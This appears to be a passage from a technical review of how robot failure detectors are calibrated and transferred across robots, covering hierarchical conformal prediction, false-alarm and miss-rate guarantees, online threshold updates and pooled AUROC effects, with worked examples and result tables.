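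In one speaker-recognition system, many people had registered during the same meeting, so their reference recordings shared a room and a microphone. This raised their average similarity to one another, and normalization subtracted that average from scores in other meetings, which lacked the shared sound. The system then rejected these speakers' genuine speech and raised many false alarms for people who had registered elsewhere. Reference rollouts from a single session on a new robot, with one object under one light, could distort the robot's mean score in the same way.

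Heo and colleagues reset the threshold after each normalization to keep false alarms at 1%, so their figures show how well the scores separated speakers, not how an old threshold would have performed.

Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021) came closer to a transfer test in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*. They fixed the calibration on their training data, applied it to datasets recorded in other conditions, and measured an error that rises when the calibration turns scores into misleading evidence. Standardizing scores against impostors from the training data lowered this error in familiar conditions, but both the ordinary and the adaptive version failed in unseen ones.

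Ferrer and colleagues trained a calibrator on speech recordings from many different conditions, with the length of the speech and features of the recording conditions as inputs. It reduced the loss by up to 85% compared with a standard system. A robot version would need labeled rollouts from many different robots.

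## False-alarm guarantees for a robot with no calibration data

Normalizing scores controls the false-alarm rate on a new robot only if that robot has already produced successful rollouts. If it has none, a guarantee that holds for any score distribution has to rely on data from other robots. Statistical methods for grouped data can do this by treating the groups as random draws from a population. Here each group is a robot, and the failure scores of its rollouts are draws from that robot's own distribution.

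*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) develops several such methods for data like repeated measurements on medical patients. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) calls the underlying assumption hierarchical exchangeability. For robots, this means that shuffling the robots, including the new one, or shuffling the rollouts within any robot would not change the joint distribution of the data. Rollouts from different robots don't have to be interchangeable. Neither paper deals with robots, and no published study seems to have applied these methods to a robot failure detector.

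### One rollout from each robot

The simplest procedure is ordinary conformal calibration with one score per robot.

1. Find $K$ robots that played no part in training the detector, each with at least one successful rollout.
2. Pick one successful rollout at random from each robot and record its highest score.
3. Set the new robot's threshold from these $K$ scores by the usual rank rule, with $K$ in place of $n$.

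If the robots are exchangeable, the same ranking argument applies as for rollouts on one robot. The minimum of $1/\alpha - 1$ now counts robots instead of successes, so a 10% false-alarm rate takes at least 9 robots and 5% takes 19. (Dunn and colleagues give $2/\alpha - 1$ for this method because their intervals also have a lower limit, which an alarm doesn't need.)

With calibration data from three robots, a new robot's score is the highest of the four with probability 1/4, so the lowest false-alarm rate anyone can guarantee is 25%. Recording a thousand more rollouts on the same three robots doesn't change this. Suppose every success scores 2 on the first robot, 3 on the second and 7 on the third. More rollouts only repeat these scores, and a fourth robot still has a one in four chance of scoring above 7. If it does, every success may set off a false alarm. Adding a safety margin to the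 threshold works only if the engineer knows how far apart robots' scores can be.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) encountered this limit in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, using electrodes that measure dopamine. Each electrode supplied about 20,000 readings, but they used only five electrodes to build their prediction intervals. When they asked for intervals that would work on more than about two thirds of new electrodes, the intervals covered every possible dopamine level. This matches the formula if two of the five electrodes are left for calibration, since 1/(2+1) is one third.

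### Using every rollout

Picking one rollout per robot wastes data and makes the threshold depend on which rollouts happen to be picked. Lee and colleagues avoid this with hierarchical conformal prediction, which gives every robot the same total weight, $1/(K+1)$, and divides it equally among that robot's successes. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new robot. The threshold $T$ is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$:

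$$\sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K+1}\cdot\frac{\#\{i : M_{r,i}\le T\}}{n_r}\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

Here $M_{r,i}$ is the highest score in success $i$ on robot $r$, which has $n_r$ recorded successes. A robot with 1,000 successes therefore counts no more than one with 10.

Rearranging the formula shows how strict the method is with few robots. If $a_r$ is the share of robot $r$'s recorded successes above the threshold, the average of $a_r$ over the $K$ robots can be at most

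$$\frac{\alpha(K+1)-1}{K}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 10%, this is 9.1% with 99 robots, 5.3% with 19 and zero with 9. So with nine robots and 100 successes each, the threshold is the highest of all 900 scores, and recording more successes can only raise it. Lee and colleagues also prove that the false-alarm rate is at least $\alpha - 2/(K+1)$ if no scores are tied. With 99 robots, the rate must then be between 8 and 10%, but with 19 it can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. A rate near zero would probably mean the detector misses many failures.

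Dunn and colleagues proposed other ways to use all the data. One averages the robots' score distributions with equal weights and leaves out the infinite score. Its error rate approaches the target as the number of robots grows, but Lee and colleagues show that with few robots it can be as high as $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/(K+1)$, or 19% for nine robots and a 10% target. Another method randomly chooses one rollout per robot, repeats this many times, and averages the resulting p-values. Dunn and colleagues could guarantee only that its error rate is at most $2\alpha$, but Lee and colleagues proved that it is at most $\alpha$. A third method, double conformal, calculates a threshold for each robot at level $\alpha/2$, then takes a high quantile of those thresholds, also at level $\alpha/2$.

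Lee and colleagues compared four methods on simulated data with a target error rate of 20%. They fitted a model on half of the groups and used the other half for calibration.

| Method | Error with 10 calibration groups of 2 | Error with 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One observation per group | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Averaged distributions | 23.4% | 20.5% |
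| Double conformal | 10.6% | 3.7% |

Taking one observation per group came closer to the target on average than hierarchical conformal prediction, but its error rate varied more between simulations. With 50 calibration groups, the reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for hierarchical conformal prediction.

### An average over robots

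These guarantees limit the average false-alarm rate over the population of robots. A 10% rate could mean that every robot gives false alarms on 10% of its successful runs, or that nine robots in ten never give a false alarm and the tenth gives one on every successful run. The tenth robot's detector would be useless, even though the guarantee held.

If the average false-alarm rate is 10%, Markov's inequality implies that a new robot has at most a 50% chance of a rate above 20%, and at most a 20% chance of one above 50%. Lee and colleagues tighten these bounds with a variant that controls the average squared rate. It takes pairs of rollouts from the same robot and keeps the lower score of each pair. If a robot's false-alarm rate is $a$, both scores in a pair exceed the threshold with probability $a^2$, so the method calibrates the pairs at $\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha$. The two bounds fall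 to 25% and 4%, but the minimum number of robots rises to $1/\alpha^2 - 1$, which is 99 for a 10% rate and 399 for 5%.

Duchi and colleagues instead guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate in a new environment is at most $\alpha$. For robots, the method would find each robot's own threshold at level $\alpha$, then take a high quantile of those thresholds, chosen by rank at level $\delta$. With both levels at 10%, this requires at least nine robots with nine successes each. Extra rollouts are more useful here because, with 100 successes per robot, each robot's own threshold is its tenth-highest score, and the shared threshold is the highest of those nine values rather than the highest of all 900 scores. However, the guarantee doesn't limit the false-alarm rate for the remaining 10% of robots, so the average over all robots could reach 19%.

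Duchi and colleagues prove that a stronger guarantee, one that holds for each individual environment (here, each robot), is essentially impossible without further assumptions. If every individual environment has zero probability of being drawn, prediction intervals that provide it must usually be infinitely wide in almost every environment. For a failure detector, the equivalent is an infinite threshold, with which it never raises an alarm.

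### Normalizing before the first rollout

Normalization can bring robots' scores closer together, which makes the average false-alarm rate more representative of each robot. The table extends the earlier example, in which failures average 2 points above successes and both have a standard deviation of 1 within each robot. Here the robots' average scores also vary, following a normal distribution. In every row, the threshold gives an average false-alarm rate of 10% across robots, assuming there are enough robots to set it exactly.

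| Standard deviation of robot averages | Threshold | Failures caught, all robots | Failures caught, typical robot | False alarms, typical robot | Robots with false alarms on over half of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.05 | 26% | 2% | 0.003% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 69% | 71% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1.28 | 76% | 76% | 10% | 0% |

In the top row, a few high-scoring robots produce nearly all the false alarms, and they raise the threshold so much that the detector catches few failures on a typical robot. Reducing the spread from 3 to 0.5 fixes most of this without changing the guaranteed false-alarm rate.

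Duchi and colleagues show that rescaling preserves their guarantee if the scaling factors are exchangeable across environments and independent of the data used to fit the model. They calculated the factor for each environment, including the new one, from a small labeled sample, such as 30 readings per electrode. A robot with no rollouts has no such sample, but they also suggest estimating the factors from descriptions of the environments. For robots, the descriptions could include the control frequency, the stored action statistics or the results of a short motion test like the six test commands of Hwang and colleagues.

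The engineer has to calculate the factor by the same rule for every robot, without tuning the rule on the calibration scores. Exchangeability would break if the engineer divided the old robots' scores by the spread of their successful policy rollouts, but the new robot's scores by the spread of its demonstrations. A poor rule keeps the guarantee if it is applied equally to all robots, although it may increase the spread and make the detector miss more failures.

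A simulation by Lee and colleagues shows how much a good rule can help. Some groups had much noisier outcomes than others, and the target error rate was 20%. With unscaled scores, the average error was 20%, but the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Dividing each score by a noise level predicted from the group's description reduced the standard deviation to about 5 points, with the same average. But they fitted the prediction on 500 groups, each described by a single number, and nobody has rollouts from 500 different robots.

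Once the new robot has a few successes, engineers can combine them with the other robots' data. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for grouped data, where each robot would be a group. It uses half of the new group's observations to adapt the score and the rest for calibration. To keep the groups exchangeable, it randomly chooses another group, assigns that group's size to the new group and removes the chosen group from calibration. With four successes on the new robot and 50 on each of the others, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 10% would require ten other robots. The method also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its distribution, which is doubtful if engineers run the same number of attempts on every robot and keep only the successes, because less reliable robots would contribute fewer.

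### Are robots a random sample?

The largest public collections show how hard it would be to find enough robots. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 types of robot. Its RT-X policies were trained on nine types of robot arm and tested on six robots. The table shows the lowest false-alarm rate each count could support if every group supplied at least one successful policy rollout and no groups were needed to train the detector.

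| What counts as a group | Number | Lowest rate, $1/(K+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Robots used to test RT-X | 6 | 14.3% |
| Robot types in the RT-X training data | 9 | 10% |
| Robot types in the collection | 22 | 4.3% |
| Datasets in the collection | 60 | 1.6% |

Twenty-two robot types would in principle be enough for a 5% false-alarm rate, but they range from single arms to two-armed and four-legged robots, which can't all attempt the same tasks. Counting datasets instead of types gives a lower rate but changes the population the guarantee covers. The Franka arm appears in more datasets than any other robot, so the guarantee would apply to another laboratory's setup drawn from a mix with many Frankas. The guarantee could hold even if the detector fails completely on a rare type of robot.

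The trajectories are even less balanced. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that four robots (the Franka, xArm, Kuka iiwa and Google Robot) account for more than 85% of the real trajectories, and many others appear in only one or two datasets. A threshold set on all the trajectories pooled would mostly reflect those four. Weighting every robot equally corrects this imbalance, but it can't correct for how the robots came to be included. Most of the datasets also each use one robot in one fixed environment, so differences between robots are mixed up with differences between rooms and tasks.

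Laboratories choose robots that they can afford, that suit their research and that other people already use, rather than drawing them at random. Companies also often design a new robot specifically to differ from existing ones. An engineer could check whether the new robot's control frequency or motion-test results fall outside the range of the calibration robots, but with nine calibration robots, an exchangeable tenth would fall outside the range on any given measurement 20% of the time. Passing the check also doesn't show that the failure scores are exchangeable.

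Training can also make the new robot different from the rest. If a policy has trained on all the calibration robots but not on the new one, it will probably behave less predictably on the new one and produce higher scores. The same applies to the detector, which is why Lee and colleagues use separate groups for training and calibration. They also describe a version that uses every group for both, by retraining the model once for each group with that group left out. The guaranteed upper limit on the error rate then doubles to $2\alpha$.

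Simulation could supply more robots. An engineer could run a policy on simulated robots with randomly chosen arms, grippers, controllers and cameras. Those robots would be exchangeable by design, so the guarantee would hold for the next simulated robot. It would cover a real robot only if that robot were exchangeable with the simulated ones. Ji and colleagues edited the images in recorded demonstrations to replace the robot with up to nine others following the same hand path, but these can't calibrate a failure detector because they aren't policy rollouts.

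The assumption is most believable for a fleet of one robot model. If a company has run the same policy on 19 copies of an arm, with the same cameras and similar tasks, the twentieth copy may well be exchangeable with them. The robots also need to be in similar condition because, as Ward and colleagues warn, hardware wear and sensor drift can shift the data after calibration. For example, a new arm may produce different scores from 19 that have been working for two years.

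## When failures no longer score above successes

A new threshold or a per-robot rescaling changes which scores set off an alarm, but it doesn't change the rollouts' ranking by score. If failures on a new robot no longer score above successes, an engineer has to change how the score is computed.

The proof takes two lines. Let $s_F$ be the highest score of a random failed rollout on one robot, and $s_S$ the highest score of a random successful one. Then

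$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_F > s_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_F = s_S).$$

If $g$ is strictly increasing, $g(s_F) > g(s_S)$ exactly when $s_F > s_S$, and ties stay ties, so neither probability changes.

Standardizing a robot's scores or dividing them by a positive constant preserves their order. Conformal p-values can worsen the ranking because they tie all scores above the highest recorded success. A threshold band that varies over the rollout can also change the order, since it subtracts a different amount at each moment.

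### A higher AUROC from the same rankings

The proof covers one robot at a time. Pooling groups that were rescaled differently can change the overall ranking, as *When, Not How Much* (2026) notes for forecasts of rare events. In this small example, robot A mostly succeeds and robot B mostly fails.

| Robot | Scores of successes | Scores of failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 8 | 6 | 0.67 |
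| B | 5 | 3, 7, 9 | 0.67 |
| B with 10 added to every score | 15 | 13, 17, 19 | 0.67 |

With the original scores, the pooled AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69. Adding 10 to B's scores raises it to 13/16, or 0.81, though the detector is no better on either robot. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a formula that splits the pooled figure into comparisons within groups and between them. In 10 of the 16 pairs, the failure is from one robot and the success is from the other. The failure scores higher in seven of those pairs before the change and in nine after it, which accounts for the whole rise.

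Pooling can also hide good detection. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that separates failures from successes perfectly within every group, but whose value depends almost entirely on the group. With three equally common groups that each fail half the time, its pooled AUROC is 0.67. They also compared 35 uncertainty scores on a language model's answers to four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons, one score beat another on every set but lost on some mixture of the sets. Giving each score the same distribution on every set removed all 66 reversals.

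Per-robot normalization can likewise raise the pooled AUROC and make a shared threshold more useful, but it can't make failures easier to recognize on any one robot.

### Refitting the last layer after every run

Jadhav and colleagues measured how a detector's ranking changes when conditions change without warning, and built a detector that keeps learning, called Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF). Before deployment, they train a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal features. After that, its hidden layers stay fixed, and SFF refits only the last, linear layer once each run's outcome is known. Leaving out a slow discount for old runs and a small stabilizing term, the new weights $\theta$ minimize

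$$\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{c \in k}\left(y_k-\theta^\top z_c\right)^2 + a\,\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2.$$

Here $z_c$ is the input to the last layer at policy call $c$, $n_k$ is the number of calls in run $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if that run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The first term fits the outcomes and counts long and short runs equally. The second term keeps the weights close to the original ones, $\bar\theta$, until enough outcomes accumulate. Because the refit changes how much each feature counts, it can change how the runs rank.

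In simulation, the policy SmolVLA ran LIBERO tasks in a long stream. The first 200 runs were ordinary. The runs after that were grouped into blocks of 60, and most blocks introduced a change, such as dimmer light, recolored objects, a camera moved by a few centimeters, or wear. One benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, supplied its own seven kinds of change. The table gives the AUROC within each task for runs 21 to 60 of the changed blocks. The reset detector retrains on recent runs when a statistical test detects a change.

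| Test set | Frozen detector | Reset detector | SFF | SFF minus frozen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 | 0.030 (0.000 to 0.063) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 | 0.050 (0.017 to 0.081) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 | 0.021 (0.005 to 0.037) |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.033 (0.011 to 0.056) |
| LIBERO-Spatial, the team's own policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 | −0.008 (−0.028 to 0.010) |

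SFF's gains over the frozen detector are small but fairly consistent, while the reset detector did worse than the frozen one. When the team pooled runs from different tasks, SFF beat the frozen detector on every set, including the last one, where it did no better when runs were compared within each task.

The change closest to a new embodiment was a form of wear that cut the action gain by 30% on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Under this wear, refitting changed the AUROC by −0.011 and −0.012 on the two test sets, and by +0.038 on the set the team used to design SFF. For worn fingers, which the camera can't see, the changes were +0.030 and +0.046. These averages have no intervals, but they give little reason to expect refitting to repair the ranking after a change of controller.

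### Recorded runs on real arms

The real-robot test uses 434 recorded runs of four VLA models on SO-101 arms. Each stream starts with 15 runs of one task, ten to train the detector and five to set its threshold. After the remaining runs of that task, the stream switches to another task without warning. Each task has its own fine-tuned copy of the policy, so the switch also changes the weights that produce the detector's inputs. The team recomputed those inputs by replaying the recorded images through the policies.

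| Policy | Runs | Frozen, before the switch | Frozen, after | Full reset at the switch | SFF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | | 0.620 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

After the switch, the frozen detector ranked failures above successes barely more often than chance, and no new threshold would have helped much. SFF did no better over the first ten runs, when both scored 0.53, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF had reached 0.71 while the frozen detector was at 0.51. With π0, the frozen detector was equally weak before and after the switch, so SFF's improvement there was not a recovery of lost performance.

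An AUROC of 0.656 is still low. If the scores of successes and failures were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that raised false alarms on 10% of successes would catch 24% of failures, compared with 12% at an AUROC of 0.536. Learning also made detection worse before the switch, when SFF averaged 0.56 and the frozen detector 0.62.

The experiment shows that a detector can stop scoring failures above successes when the task and the policy's weights change. It used the same arm throughout, so it doesn't measure the effect of a new one. But a new arm often comes with a newly fine-tuned policy, and that alone could cause the same problem in a detector that uses the policy's internal features.

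### A threshold that moves only after successes

SFF adjusts its threshold $\tau$ separately from its ranking. After each successful run with highest score $M$, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, it sets

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[M>\tau]-\alpha),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the run set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha$ = 10% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These movements balance when one success in ten sets off an alarm.

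The rule has a long-run guarantee that needs no exchangeability. After $N$ successes, the threshold has moved by $\eta$ times the difference between the number of false alarms and $\alpha N$. It can't move far, because above 1 there are no alarms and it falls, while below 0 every success sets one off and it rises. The false-alarm rate so far is therefore within

$$\frac{1+\eta}{\eta N} = \frac{21}{N}$$

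of $\alpha$. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove the general version for any bounded scores.

After 1,000 successes, the rate must lie between 7.9 and 12.1%. After 100, it can be anywhere from 0 to 31%, so the bound is of little use in a robot's first weeks. It also limits only the average rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a constant step size, the threshold keeps returning to levels where every success would set off an alarm and to levels where none would, even if conditions never change. Steps that shrink over time avoid this, but they also make the threshold slower to adapt when conditions do change.

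In simulation, SFF's overall false-alarm rate was 8.2 to 8.9%, depending on the test set, compared with 8.2 to 23.2% for a *SAFE* probe with a fixed band. The two detectors use different scores, so the threshold rule may not explain the whole difference. When the light and the objects changed together, SFF's rate rose to 19 to 37%. Many runs failed under those conditions, which left few successes for correcting the threshold. On one test set, 77% failed, so a block of 60 runs contained only about 14 successes.

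Moving the threshold after failures as well would be a mistake, because the rule would count correct alarms as errors. When the team tried this on one set, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the detector caught only 29% of failures, down from 94%.

SFF caught more failures than the frozen detector under the same threshold rule, for example 80% compared with 58% on LIBERO-10. These figures count alarms up to the timeout, and SFF's last layer can give elapsed time its own weight, so some of the extra alarms may reflect only long runs. On the team's own policy, SFF caught 97% of failures compared with 67%, even though its AUROC was no higher when the team cut all runs to equal length. On LIBERO-10, alarms raised before the task's shortest successful run caught 48% of failures with SFF and 39% with the frozen detector.

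The team reported no false-alarm rate on real robots to compare with these. Calibrating a threshold to a 10% false-alarm target takes at least nine successes, and each real stream had only five calibration runs, so the team set the target at 50% instead.

### The cost of outcome labels

SFF assumes that someone or something correctly labels every run as a success or a failure. Jadhav and colleagues tested how poor labels affect the ranking. On the real runs, flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the AUROC by 0.036, leaving out half lowered it by 0.060, and delaying each label by five runs lowered it by 0.021. In simulation, missing and late labels did little harm, probably because there were more labels overall.

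When a detector stops the robot, the run can't be labeled because nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. In simulation, stopping half of the runs that triggered an alarm barely changed the ranking. The threshold is more vulnerable because, as in ordinary calibration, stopping runs removes the highest-scoring successes from the data.

In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) also retrain a small last stage, but in one batch. Their detector reads the internal state of VLA-JEPA, a robot policy with a built-in world model, and adds only 33,985 trained parameters. They trained it on simulated LIBERO rollouts, then tested it on real robots before and after retraining the last stage on labeled runs from each robot.

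| Robot and policy | Labeled runs available for each fit | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPER X, VLA-JEPA | 80 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| SO-101, a reinforcement-learning policy | about 47 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Franka, π0-FAST | about 620 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

This is more direct evidence about new robots than the SFF test, and it suggests that the world model's state contains information about failure that the detector didn't learn to use in simulated training. The original detector did worst on the Franka, even though the simulation used the same type of arm. But Pei and colleagues scored the robots differently. For the PIPER X and the SO-101, they used only the end of each recording, when a failure may be obvious, while for the Franka they took the highest score over the run.

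A score that needs no training may sometimes be a better first step than collecting labels. On three simulated tasks that *FARM*'s detector hadn't trained on, STAC-Single, a consistency score of this kind, reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for the detector. With 35 labeled runs per task, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.74.

### Telling the detector what changed

Another approach gives the detector the type of change as an input. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu and colleagues classify each unfamiliar starting image and instruction into one of seven types, with 91% accuracy. The type called "Robot" means a new starting position, not a new arm. Their failure predictor is a logistic regression that adds a fixed amount for each type to the score before converting the score to a probability.

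Adding a fixed amount to the score of every rollout of one type doesn't change their order within that type, so it mainly helps with comparisons between types. Camera changes made 78% of rollouts fail and layout changes only 28%, so the type alone gives an AUROC of 0.67 without any information about how the rollout is going. Adding the type to features of the robot's actions raised the AUROC only from 0.776 to 0.791. Adding a running average of the policy's internal features, which differ from rollout to rollout, raised it to 0.850. Giving the detector a robot's name in the same way would amount to setting a separate threshold for that robot.

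Engineers could instead choose a different score for each type of policy. Jerk ranks VQ-BeT's failures well but Diffusion Policy's worse than chance, so Gupta recommends using jerk only for policies that output discrete codes, and combining direction reversals with momentum coherence for diffusion policies. However, direction reversals were the best single score for all three policies tested, so the policy type affects only the choice of a second score.

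The best score also depends on the task. In the SFF experiments with the SmolVLA policy, a novelty score had the highest AUROC of the main detectors on LIBERO-Goal, at 0.805. On LIBERO-10, with the same policy, its AUROC was 0.663, below the frozen detector's.

An engineer choosing a score for a new robot therefore needs both failures and successes from that robot. With ten of each, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.10 by a common approximation, so the engineer could easily pick the wrong score. *EgoOddball* treats a task as a valid test only if it has at least five failures and five successes, which is a low minimum.

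### Estimating the miss rate

Because calibration uses only successes, a detector can meet its false-alarm target exactly and still miss nearly every failure.

A detector with a good AUROC can still miss every failure at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose 12% of successes involve a clumsy recovery and score above every failure, while the other 88% score below every failure. The AUROC is 0.88, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 10% of successes is higher than every failure's score, so it catches none of them.

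The only direct way to measure the miss rate is to record failures and count how many set off no alarm. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a system that caught 15 of 18 failures while a real robot packed reels, a miss rate of 17% with a 95% interval of 4 to 41%. The table shows how uncertain the miss rate remains when a detector catches every failure but there are few of them, and how many attempts it takes to collect those failures if the policy fails 20% of the time.

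| Failures recorded, all caught | Attempts needed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 45% |
| 10 | 50 | 26% |
| 30 | 150 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 295 | 5% |

An engineer can instead calibrate the threshold on failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. It applies the usual ranking argument to recorded failures, setting the threshold low enough that a new failure would rarely score below it. To guarantee a miss rate of at most $\epsilon$, the method needs more than $1/\epsilon - 1$ failures, or at least 20 for a 5% miss rate.

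This needs fewer failures than the table lists because the guarantee, like the one for false alarms, holds only on average over calibration sets. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), many individual detectors calibrated by conformal prediction exceeded their target error.

The method also does not control the false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues prove that with $T$ recorded failures and a limit of $\epsilon$ on the miss rate, any warning rule that uses only the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(T+1)\epsilon$. With nine failures and a 5% limit on misses, at least half of all successes would set off an alarm.

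When scores separate failures from successes less well, catching the same share of failures causes more false alarms, regardless of how common failures are. In the made-up example where failures average two standard deviations above successes, a threshold that catches 95% of failures gives false alarms on 36% of successes. If the gap shrinks to half a standard deviation on a new robot, catching 95% of failures means false alarms on 87% of successes.

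Better policies make the miss rate harder to measure. If a policy fails 5% of the time, collecting 59 failures takes about 1,180 attempts. An engineer could collect them sooner by moving objects out of reach or loosening the gripper, but those failures may be easier or harder to detect than those in ordinary work.
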